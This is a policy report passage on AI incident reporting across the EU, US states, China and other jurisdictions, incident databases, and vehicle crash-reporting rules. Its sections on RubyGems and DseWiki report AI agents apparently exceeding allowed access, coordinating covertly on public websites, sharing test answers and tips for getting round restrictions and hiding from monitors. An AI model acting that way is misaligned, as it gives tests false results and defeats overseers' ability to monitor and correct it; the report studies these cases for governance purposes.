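This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine these providers until a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

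Article 55 sets no fixed deadline, but the general-purpose AI code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harms. They then send updates until they have resolved the incident, and submit a final report afterwards.

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. The template's fields match the information that the code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal, the Commission has also said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

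Near misses take a different route. The code defines them, but the provider decides whether one matters enough to pass on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider does so only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the event materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The AI Office would probably first learn of the event from an update to the provider's safety framework or its report on the model. GovAI points out that the EU regime does not require companies to share lessons routinely across the industry, so other developers may never hear of it.

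### RubyGems and the cost of an unclear duty

In May 2026 RubyGems, an online registry where programmers download shared code, suspended new account registrations after what looked like malicious activity. Independent security researchers later concluded that OpenAI's agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). In their report, published on 11 September, the researchers also claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw.

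OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A week after the researchers' account, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the law. A pause in registrations injures nobody, and the registry can reverse it. The most plausible ground for a report would be serious harm to property, but the Commission has not said how much harm there must be before a model provider has to report it under Article 55.

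The timing is just as unclear. "Without undue delay" could run from May, if OpenAI knew then what its agents were doing, or from September, if it learned of the problem from the researchers. A regulator could show that a year's silence was undue delay, so Schwab and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they argue that a duty with no stated period has no point at which a company can breach it. But their argument is fair for disputes over days or weeks, when an early warning is most useful.

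OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but not an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company may read "serious incident" narrowly and report only the gravest of its known cases. The law plausibly allows that reading, so OpenAI had little reason to choose a broader one. Earlier in September the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously, but this general appeal did not define the threshold for reporting.

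The Commission's template would not have helped either, because it sets out what to write once a company has decided to report. Guidance on what counts as a serious incident under Article 55, with examples from 2026, would help more. Until that guidance exists, the AI Office has to enforce criteria that the companies partly define. Martino Lena finds this problem across the Office's work on frontier models. The Office did learn about RubyGems and could ask questions, but only four months after the event, once outsiders had detected it.

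### The state channels in the United States

California's law creates the most detailed reporting channel in the United States. The statute, as Counsel Stack publishes it, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Because that authority does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services, the office might learn of the most urgent cases later than a local police department.

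The form has four fields:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short, plain description;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer may amend its report if it learns more, but it does not have to. Members of the public can report through the same mechanism. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The law sets no deadline for the review and does not say what should follow it, whereas the EU's Article 73 requires authorities to act within seven days.

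The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or the emergency office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For companies with billions of dollars in revenue, the damage to their reputation if the failure became public would probably be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

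From 2027, New York and Illinois will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Because the three laws share one definition of a reportable incident, a developer covered by all of them will in practice have to be ready to report within three days. It could then send the same facts to California well before that state's deadline.

### The voluntary federal channel

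The federal government has no equivalent statute, only the White House task force's instruction to disclose incidents immediately and voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA. The task force's reporting process is still being designed. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta put it, and they face no AI-specific federal penalty if they report nothing.

Who receives a report can affect how quickly a government responds. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a general public inbox in Canberra, and a federal channel could lose time in the same way if a report arrives at an office without engineers or a duty officer. If a central contact forwarded each report to the affected agency, developers would not have to search for the right address during an incident.

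California's law could give voluntary federal guidance legal force. The emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. It complies with California's reporting rules as long as it meets that standard, but failing to meet it violates California law.

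The federal document does not have to require any report to California. If the state designated one, developers could report only to the federal government, and California's emergency office would depend on federal officials to share the reports. Companies would avoid filing a duplicate form, but the state would no longer get incident information directly. The October guidance would qualify only if its reporting standards match California's, which would be hard because it lets each company set its own criteria and severity scores.

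Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have also agreed to share information with one another about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its implementation and use unclear. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind such exchanges, calls for timely notification of the right actors. A government benefits from these warnings only if a company passes them on.

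### China, Australia and the comparative surveys

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI systems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China spreads its reporting duties over several rules. Cheng and McKernon found in *AI Incident Reporting: A Regulatory Review* (2024) that China's leading AI measures refer to reporting the distribution of unlawful information to the government. A broader measure on cybersecurity incidents, still a draft when they described it, was meant to consolidate scattered reporting requirements. Harms from frontier models would be reported through the same channel as other cyber incidents.

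That measure, which took effect in November 2025, gives most network operators four hours to report a relatively major incident and operators of critical information infrastructure one hour. These deadlines are much shorter than any in the EU or the American states, but the rules were built around networks and data, so a model that gives thousands of people wrong advice without any security failure might not trigger them.

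Two surveys published in 2026 show that complete reporting duties are rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty "AI middle powers", meaning jurisdictions that matter to AI governance but host no frontier developer. The group includes the EU but not the United States or China. The researchers looked for four elements: a body to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if even one is missing.

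A review of twenty jurisdictions found 27 operative provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting, and 78 cases where it confirmed that no rule existed. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law. Of the 27 provisions, 19 state no consequence for noncompliance and only six set a fixed deadline.

Three reporting rules have both a deadline and a consequence. Two are EU rules, Article 73 and the Omnibus route to the AI Office. The third is a Brazilian resolution that requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Both EU rules depend on the high-risk category, which the Omnibus postponed, so only the Brazilian resolution has much to apply to today, and it covers only the judiciary.

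The count of 27 provisions overstates how much reporting to expect, because some are recommendations, others are in bills that have not passed, and six only commit an authority to build or empower a system that does not yet operate. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force for providers to report serious AI incidents.

Australia, for example, has 45 provisions across the four areas of AI governance that the survey covers, but only two concern incident reporting, and the one that applies to providers is non-binding guidance. So when an OpenAI model entered the Medicare statistics portal in June, the company faced no AI-specific reporting deadline in Australia. Any proposal to prevent a repeat would have to create all four elements for providers and cover models being tested abroad, as this one was.

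Several countries route AI incidents through existing channels. Indian guidelines use the national cyber-incident team's six-hour deadline. South Korea's general AI law has no channel for reporting serious incidents, but the country's financial supervisor has voluntary guidance that asks firms to report immediately if an AI incident could escalate into systemic risk. The guidance also includes incidents that may still occur, so it is one of the few texts anywhere to cover near misses.

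Using an existing reporting channel is quick, because the regulator already knows the firms and has powers over them. But firms still have to report only the events the channel was designed for. The benefits chatbot leaked no data, suffered no outage and made no suspicious payment, so a duty to report any of those events would not cover it. One way around this is to add AI to the existing channel's instructions, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority did when it told firms to file a report if a suspicion arises through the use of generative AI or deepfakes. This also lets officials find the AI cases later.

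*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), scored 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Only around a quarter of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. About two-thirds had such arrangements for identifying and monitoring signals of risk, and around 40% had them for responding to incidents. Fewer than 30% had them for cross-border notification and joint exercises.

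The two surveys use different methods and samples, so their figures cannot be combined, but both find that reporting lags behind other parts of AI governance. The second also suggests that more governments monitor for problems than give companies a dependable channel for reporting them. Its scores are based on public documents, so they measure whether a channel exists and looks stable, and a country could score well without ever receiving a useful report.

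Working reporting channels do not by themselves give governments an overall picture. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that creates a body to combine reports across providers and models. If 41 benefits offices used chatbots from several suppliers, all built on the same faulty model, each supplier would report only on its own product. The Commission comes closest to having an overall picture, because national authorities must forward every Article 73 report to it, but Article 73 does not require it to look for common causes.

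### How heavy the burden is

The forms are a weak basis for critics' complaint that reporting mandates burden companies. A competent employee could fill in the four fields on California's form in an afternoon, and the EU accepts an incomplete first report. California also judged that the most prominent incident of 2026 fell below its threshold, so the law did not require a report on it.

Deciding whether an incident must be reported takes more work than filling in the form. The second field of California's form requires the developer to explain why the incident qualifies, which can take an investigation in a case of suspected deception. In the EU, the provider has to establish at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm. Vague thresholds add to this work because lawyers and engineers must argue over every borderline case. A clear list of reportable events would therefore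 reduce the burden and produce more reports, which weakens the usual assumption that lawmakers must choose between the two.

After reporting an incident, the provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities under Article 73. These tasks can take weeks, although a responsible company would do most of them even if the law did not require it. Requiring duplicate reports is harder to justify. The Act already removes some of this duplication. Providers subject to equivalent EU reporting rules need to report only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73, and the same limit applies to medical devices.

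The critics' best argument is the fear of lawsuits. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop claimants from using the facts in it. California exempts reports from public records requests, but the provision does not mention court proceedings. GovAI recommends piloting "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. India's planned national AI incident database would go further, as reports would carry no threat of penalty.

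This kind of protection suits near misses and early notices, where the authority mainly wants information it would not otherwise get. It is harder to justify for a company that hid a serious incident and came forward only when it was about to be exposed. A safe harbour could protect what a company reports within the deadline but keep penalties for late reports and for the harm itself.

None of the authorities that run these channels appears to have published how many reports it has received, so outsiders cannot test the burden objection against real numbers. The Commission has confirmed individual cases when journalists asked. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The total may be very small, because few companies develop frontier models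 and the state's threshold is high. The office may then struggle to describe the incidents in useful detail without identifying the companies involved.

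## How incidents are found when no company reports them

In late August 2026 a small group of researchers discovered that AI agents from OpenAI had taken over DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents left about 18,000 posts, using the site as a message board to share answers to test questions and tips for getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding from its monitors.

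### From a dormant wiki to a filing in Brussels

The researchers, who included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had no tip to follow when they searched the open web for other stray agents after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, which kinds of software let a visitor change a page using the same type of request that normally only opens it. Agents with read-only access to the web could still write on such sites. The model's answer included early wikis, and the researchers then used a script to probe each category.

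| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and deletes them as spam |
| 16–22 June | Agents make about 13,000 edits, then stop |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits |
| Late August | The researchers find the pages |
| 4 September | They publish, and Reuters reports the case |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms it |
| 7 September | The European Commission says it has a report from OpenAI |

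Journalists reported that the agents used the wiki for two months. They used DseWiki itself for a little under six weeks, according to Willison's dates, though they had left test edits on a related site from 11 May.

The evidence against OpenAI was circumstantial at first. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that about half the agents had chosen names such as "OpenAIResearcher" and that server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw repeated visits from OpenAI employees. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity ended abruptly after such visits. If those visits explain why the edits stopped on 22 June, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki 75 days before the company confirmed the case.

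OpenAI has not said when it learned of the problem. It called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. On 16 September it published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

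The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls this the one detail on which the duty to report "without undue delay" depends. The date would also show whether the AI Office needed the researchers to learn of the incident. If the report came in July, the official channel worked and only the public did not know, but if it came after 4 September, the Office may have learned of the incident from the news. Euractiv later counted the wiki among the incidents OpenAI had not reported, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement.

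OpenAI more likely detected the incident and kept it quiet than missed it, given the employees' visits and the Reuters sources who said its officials had known for weeks. TNW's conclusion that none of the monitoring in place, including OpenAI's own, caught the agents is therefore doubtful. If the company did keep quiet, better internal detection would not have fixed the problem.

### Searching the open web

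Within five days of the first report, six other groups of investigators had told Reuters or posted online that the same agents had left messages on more than ten other websites, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. The investigators matched text from the German wiki to identical text elsewhere, compared usernames, and looked for the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa.

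Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, while a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely activity to at least 14. No one is responsible for checking these counts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that much of the volunteers' material lacks independent confirmation and that they had not traced most of the new sites to any company. The main safeguard is that others can repeat the work. Von Arx's group published its data, and Willison turned it into a database that anyone can search.

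This kind of search finds only what agents leave in public, so it would have missed the Medicare access.

The British Centre for Long-Term Resilience uses a different public source, people's posts about their own AI tools. Users share screenshots and transcripts when an assistant deletes their files or lies about what it has done. An analyst can collect such posts by keyword, use a language model to discard jokes and ordinary errors, and read the rest. A transcript often shows the wording of the instruction and the response, which a news story may leave out. But users can crop or fake a screenshot, and those who post are probably more technical than the average user, so this method would miss the carers whom the benefits chatbot misled.

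Incidents can also be found in companies' own publications. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes how an AI agent searched public documents and found 21 incidents in Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models, and three in an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. The difference between Anthropic's count and OpenAI's mostly reflects how much each company had written down, so using the counts to rank them would penalise the more open one. The compilers also warn that they cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies never reported or never caught.

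### People who complain and people who leak

Even companies with extensive automated monitoring depend on people to notice faults. An analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people reported 38.3% of them and automated monitors caught the rest. The figure covers only detected incidents, and it comes from cloud platforms, where software can easily recognise many failures, such as outages. Wrong advice is harder for software to recognise, so people probably report a larger share of incidents in a product like the benefits chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues add that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, which leaves only the people affected to report them.

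People harmed by an AI system usually complain to the company or to the office that served them. Some go to the police or a journalist. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database calls user complaints and bug reports "incident analogues", because companies collect them without labelling them as harm. A regulator that wants them has to ask for complaints, because a search of a company's records for "AI incidents" might find nothing.

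Complaints are numerous, but it is hard to tell how many incidents they represent. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users notify online platforms of illegal content. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses these notices to build an index of AI incidents, but warns that several notices may concern the same event. The data also do not link a platform's actions to particular notices, so an outsider cannot tell how many notices were justified.

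The wiki case shows how easily a complaint can lead to no action. The wiki's moderator saw the posts nine days after they began and reasonably treated them as spam. The operator then spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch and that he preferred not to say whether he had contacted the authorities. A moderator has no reason to suspect that many strange links come from a frontier developer's test, and the police would not know what to do with them. A report of the links would have been useful only to an office that had seen the same links on other sites.

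Whistleblowers can reveal what outsiders cannot see, especially what a company knew and when. Two people familiar with the wiki case told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it secret. Four people said that attempts to widen an internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. Willison calls this denial "quite narrow", and it does not address whether anyone outside the legal team resisted.

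Reporters check such claims by finding several sources and asking the company to respond, but readers cannot repeat the check. Nobody publishes a count of such disclosures, and a low count could mean either that little went wrong or that staff were afraid to speak. Insiders also have to understand what they have seen. The benefits office has no AI safety staff, and its supplier may have only a few engineers. Leaks are therefore most useful for large developers, where many people know about an incident and some of them disagree with how managers handled it. Leaks can also reveal incidents that a company won't disclose when officials ask. Nolan reports that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them said the company refused to answer.

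### Databases built from the news

The largest public collections start from journalism. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works in five steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
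2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately, and the most common label decides how the monitor classifies the event.
4. Another model writes a title, summary and other details from three articles in different outlets.
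5. The software compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model decides whether to merge them.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Its methodology page gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards per day, around ten in one place and an average of 30 in another. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to create a second entry. News of a court ruling two years after an accident could therefore look like a new accident.

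The monitor produced three entries for the wiki case in three days. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the takeover to May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the case with the attack on Hugging Face. The merging step failed even though all three entries fell within the four-day limit. The invented dates may have contributed by making one event look like several. Counting these entries would give three incidents instead of two, and plotting them by year could place the wiki takeover before the agents involved existed.

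The AI Incident Database relies more on people. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), contributors submit news reports, volunteer editors review them, and the database groups all reports on one event under a single number. Human editing was clearly better, at least in the wiki case. The database has one entry for it, Incident 1668, with three reports and the correct starting date of 24 May 2026. The entry keeps the researchers' claims separate from OpenAI's objections.

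The database is also much slower and smaller. It held 869 incidents in January 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by one of the database's editors, reports 148 additions from May to July 2026, or about 1.6 a day, up from 109 in the previous three months. Many of the events were old. One wrongful arrest added in 2026 took place in 2021.

AIAAIC, a third repository, also depends on manual curation and accepts submissions from the public. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so it can record a dispute over a system before anyone has shown harm. But it defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes most of what a government would want to discover. A fourth collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, applies new labels to records from the AI Incident Database, so combining its totals with the others would count the same incidents twice.

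None of these collections records much about why an AI agent misbehaved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares them and finds that only the AI Incident Database has fields for autonomy and causes, and these are optional. The registry requires these details in its own entries. That should help engineers build tests from past failures, although news stories often lack the details.

### Why counts mislead

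The number of reports depends on how many people use a system, how often it harms them, and how many of those harms reach the database. If chatbots like the benefits office's spread across a country, reports could rise even if the chatbots harmed people no more often than before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| People harmed per 10,000 users | 2 | 1 |
| People harmed | 400 | 500 |
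| Share of harms that reach the database | 10% | 16% |
| Reports | 40 | 80 |

Reports doubled even though the chatbots' rate of harm per user fell by half. Use grew by a factor of 2.5, and the share of harms that were reported rose by a factor of 1.6, perhaps because a newspaper ran a series on benefits errors (2.5 × 0.5 × 1.6 = 2). A minister who saw only the number of reports in the last row might withdraw a product that was improving. The number of people harmed still rose from 400 to 500, so an office that has to repay them would be right to hire more staff.

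The opposite mistake, missing a real rise in harm, is more dangerous. Suppose that in year 3 the number of users stays the same and the harm rate returns to 2 in 10,000, so 1,000 people suffer harm. If journalists have lost interest and only 8% of cases reach the database, it again receives 80 reports, even though harm has doubled. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that the share of harms reported will fall in this way as AI becomes routine, and suggests that under-reporting now probably far outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

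*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that analysts first set a precise question, including who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period, and then estimate harm and exposure separately. The framework classifies a trend as "mitigating" if exposure rises while the harm rate falls, and as "escalating" if both rise. An escalating trend calls for an urgent response. If the evidence cannot support even a rough estimate, the analyst should not classify the trend.

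Their case study shows how little a count of entries can mean. They looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users in the United States sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The 2024 entries each described one death. The 2025 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because some summarised whole groups of conversations, and three others described safety tests. Entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases rose at least five-thousandfold, but neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

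Uneven language coverage also distorts incident counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Editors can correct for this, but their corrections distort the counts too. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, searched the local press and worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The search was still useful because it preserved cases that the international press had missed.

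Dividing incident counts by the amount of AI news does not turn them into a measure of risk either. The OECD notes on its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers published more about AI companies' stock prices. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and tracks which gain or lose coverage. This is a sound way to study what the press is worried about, and a government could use it to see which harms are getting less coverage. To measure risk, the government would need figures on how much AI is used, which companies mostly hold.

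### What public health methods can add

Health agencies have always had to act on incomplete case counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow their methods and ask a looser question than "how large is the risk?". They try to place each type of incident in one of six phases:

- no evidence that it has occurred;
- rare;
- expanding rapidly without effective controls;
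- endemic and unmitigated;
- endemic but mitigated;
- rare and mitigated.

The first phase means only that nobody has seen a case. An incident type can also move backwards if a safeguard stops working.

Their data came from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025. They corrected the counts for reporting delays, the number of systems in use and swings in media attention, then used statistical methods to look for phase changes. They tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and publishes the miles driven, so they had reliable data for comparison. The database contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. No incidents occurred in 57% of the months, and the average reporting delay was 170 days.

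There were too few cases for the statistical model alone to determine the phase reliably. Abraham and colleagues call their own and similar model-centred methods inadequate for judging risk. They argue that a panel of experts who know the technology can still reach a useful judgment if it sees the corrected data, much as health officials declare a phase of an epidemic without an exact count.

Their second case was deepfakes, for which no mandatory reports exist. To estimate how widely people used the technology, they counted the "stars" given to eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved the weight of each star every two years. They adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake" and looked for lasting breaks in the series. They found a one-way shift, whereas the self-driving incidents rose and fell in cycles. This result is much weaker than the one for cars,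 because stars measure programmers' interest and don't capture use by fraudsters who pay for a ready-made service.

In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, cite this as a reason to follow a more careful procedure when making such declarations. A government that wants to use the phases should therefore publish who sat on the panel and what evidence would change its conclusion. It should not expect early warning from the data, which arrive almost six months late on average.

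### Running the search or paying for it

Governments could run these searches themselves or fund the people who already do. McGregor wanted companies and governments to contribute to a shared network of incident collections, but writes that after eight years it has not developed as hoped. Companies hold back because they fear lawsuits, and governments face political resistance because official data on harm could increase the liability of powerful firms. McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, where official collection is familiar and less contentious, and broaden later. This advice is politically realistic, but a government that followed it would start with cases like Hugging Face and only get to cases like the benefits chatbot last.

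Searching for incidents requires no special powers. The researchers who found the wiki used scripts and a commercially available AI model, and within days several groups were testing different methods on the same problem. A single official team would probably have searched less widely. Outside groups are also better placed to record failures in the government's own services, and some whistleblowers will talk to a reporter but never to an official. The OECD could improve its monitor cheaply by paying editors to check entries on the most serious cases, starting with the dates.

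The weakness of outside groups is that they don't search consistently. Volunteers search when a story is exciting, and whether Kosovo appears in the record depends on an editor's curiosity. Stable public funding would help them search more regularly, especially for languages and harms that attract little attention, as long as officials cannot withdraw the money when they dislike a finding.

A government gains most from doing the follow-up itself. It can compare a public trace with confidential company reports that outside databases lack, and it can demand records if it has the legal power. The volunteers knew that some of the agents' traffic came from Azure, but they could not make Microsoft disclose which customer had rented the servers. A few officials with the power to demand records and a standing arrangement to receive outsiders' findings would add more than another database of news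 stories.

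## What vehicle, medical and aviation regulators show about reporting

Most AI-specific reporting laws are too new to judge by their results. Regulators of vehicles, medical devices and aircraft have collected reports for years, and vehicle and medical device regulators already receive reports about products that contain AI. Regulators in these fields have had to deal with companies that cannot tell when their own products fail and staff who are afraid to admit mistakes.

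### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since June 2021. It used an existing power to demand information, so it didn't need a new law from Congress. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency has listed. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

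A company must report a crash that had one of the listed results if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
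| Only property damage, usually above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |

The company does not have to decide whether its software was at fault, so the test is much easier to apply than the EU's, which depends on a likely causal link. The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, and an unverified claim in a news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

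Until June 2025, the rule described by Gailmard and colleagues gave developers of automated driving systems one day to report a crash. The 2025 amendment gave them four more days and set the $1,000 threshold. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, or any company to file a monthly report when nothing had happened. These changes were probably worthwhile. Investigators usually recognise a defect from a pattern of crashes over weeks or months, so four more days make little difference to them, and they have fewer empty forms to read. The delay would matter more if a fault were so dangerous that the whole fleet should stop at once.

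On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page, where it publishes the reports, NHTSA warns that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. Readers therefore cannot calculate crash rates or rank companies by safety from the reports alone. The same caution applies to the more than 736 crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot from 2019 to 2023 that Dixon and Frase (2024) cite in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*.

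Differences in recording equipment distort the comparison further. Robotaxis carry many sensors and send data back to their operators, who can report quickly and in detail. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some record very little, so the manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer that installs better equipment will learn of more crashes, which makes its cars appear more dangerous. The order does not correct this, because it requires companies to pass on new information they receive but not to look for it.

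Duplicate reports also remain, because two companies with different information may both report the same crash. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was built for. Outside researchers would need those three fields to work out what went wrong.

Even so, flawed reports can show investigators where to look. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency began investigating the robotaxi developer Avride on 6 May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which caused a minor injury. Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow down or hit objects that partly blocked the lane, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. On 20 August, NHTSA received a recall notice for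 the whole fleet of 223 vehicles, which Avride was to update by the end of the month.

### Waymo and the closed freeways

In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a problem that the crash order could not detect. It recalled thousands of cars after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem recurred in November.

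| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Three Waymo cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 |
| 6 | Waymo finishes a software update on obeying hand signals from police |
| 11 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| By 17 | Waymo halts freeway rides across the country |
| 19 | Waymo files two recalls with NHTSA |

The entry on 5 November comes from the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that a video had spread online of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. The department called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

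Waymo told Reuters that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the freeway closures, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). If so, the standing order did not require the company to report any of them. Robotaxis have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and in July NHTSA's head complained of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A car can do any of these things many times before it hits anyone. NHTSA can investigate events other than crashes, but it depends on police, passengers and bystanders to report them.

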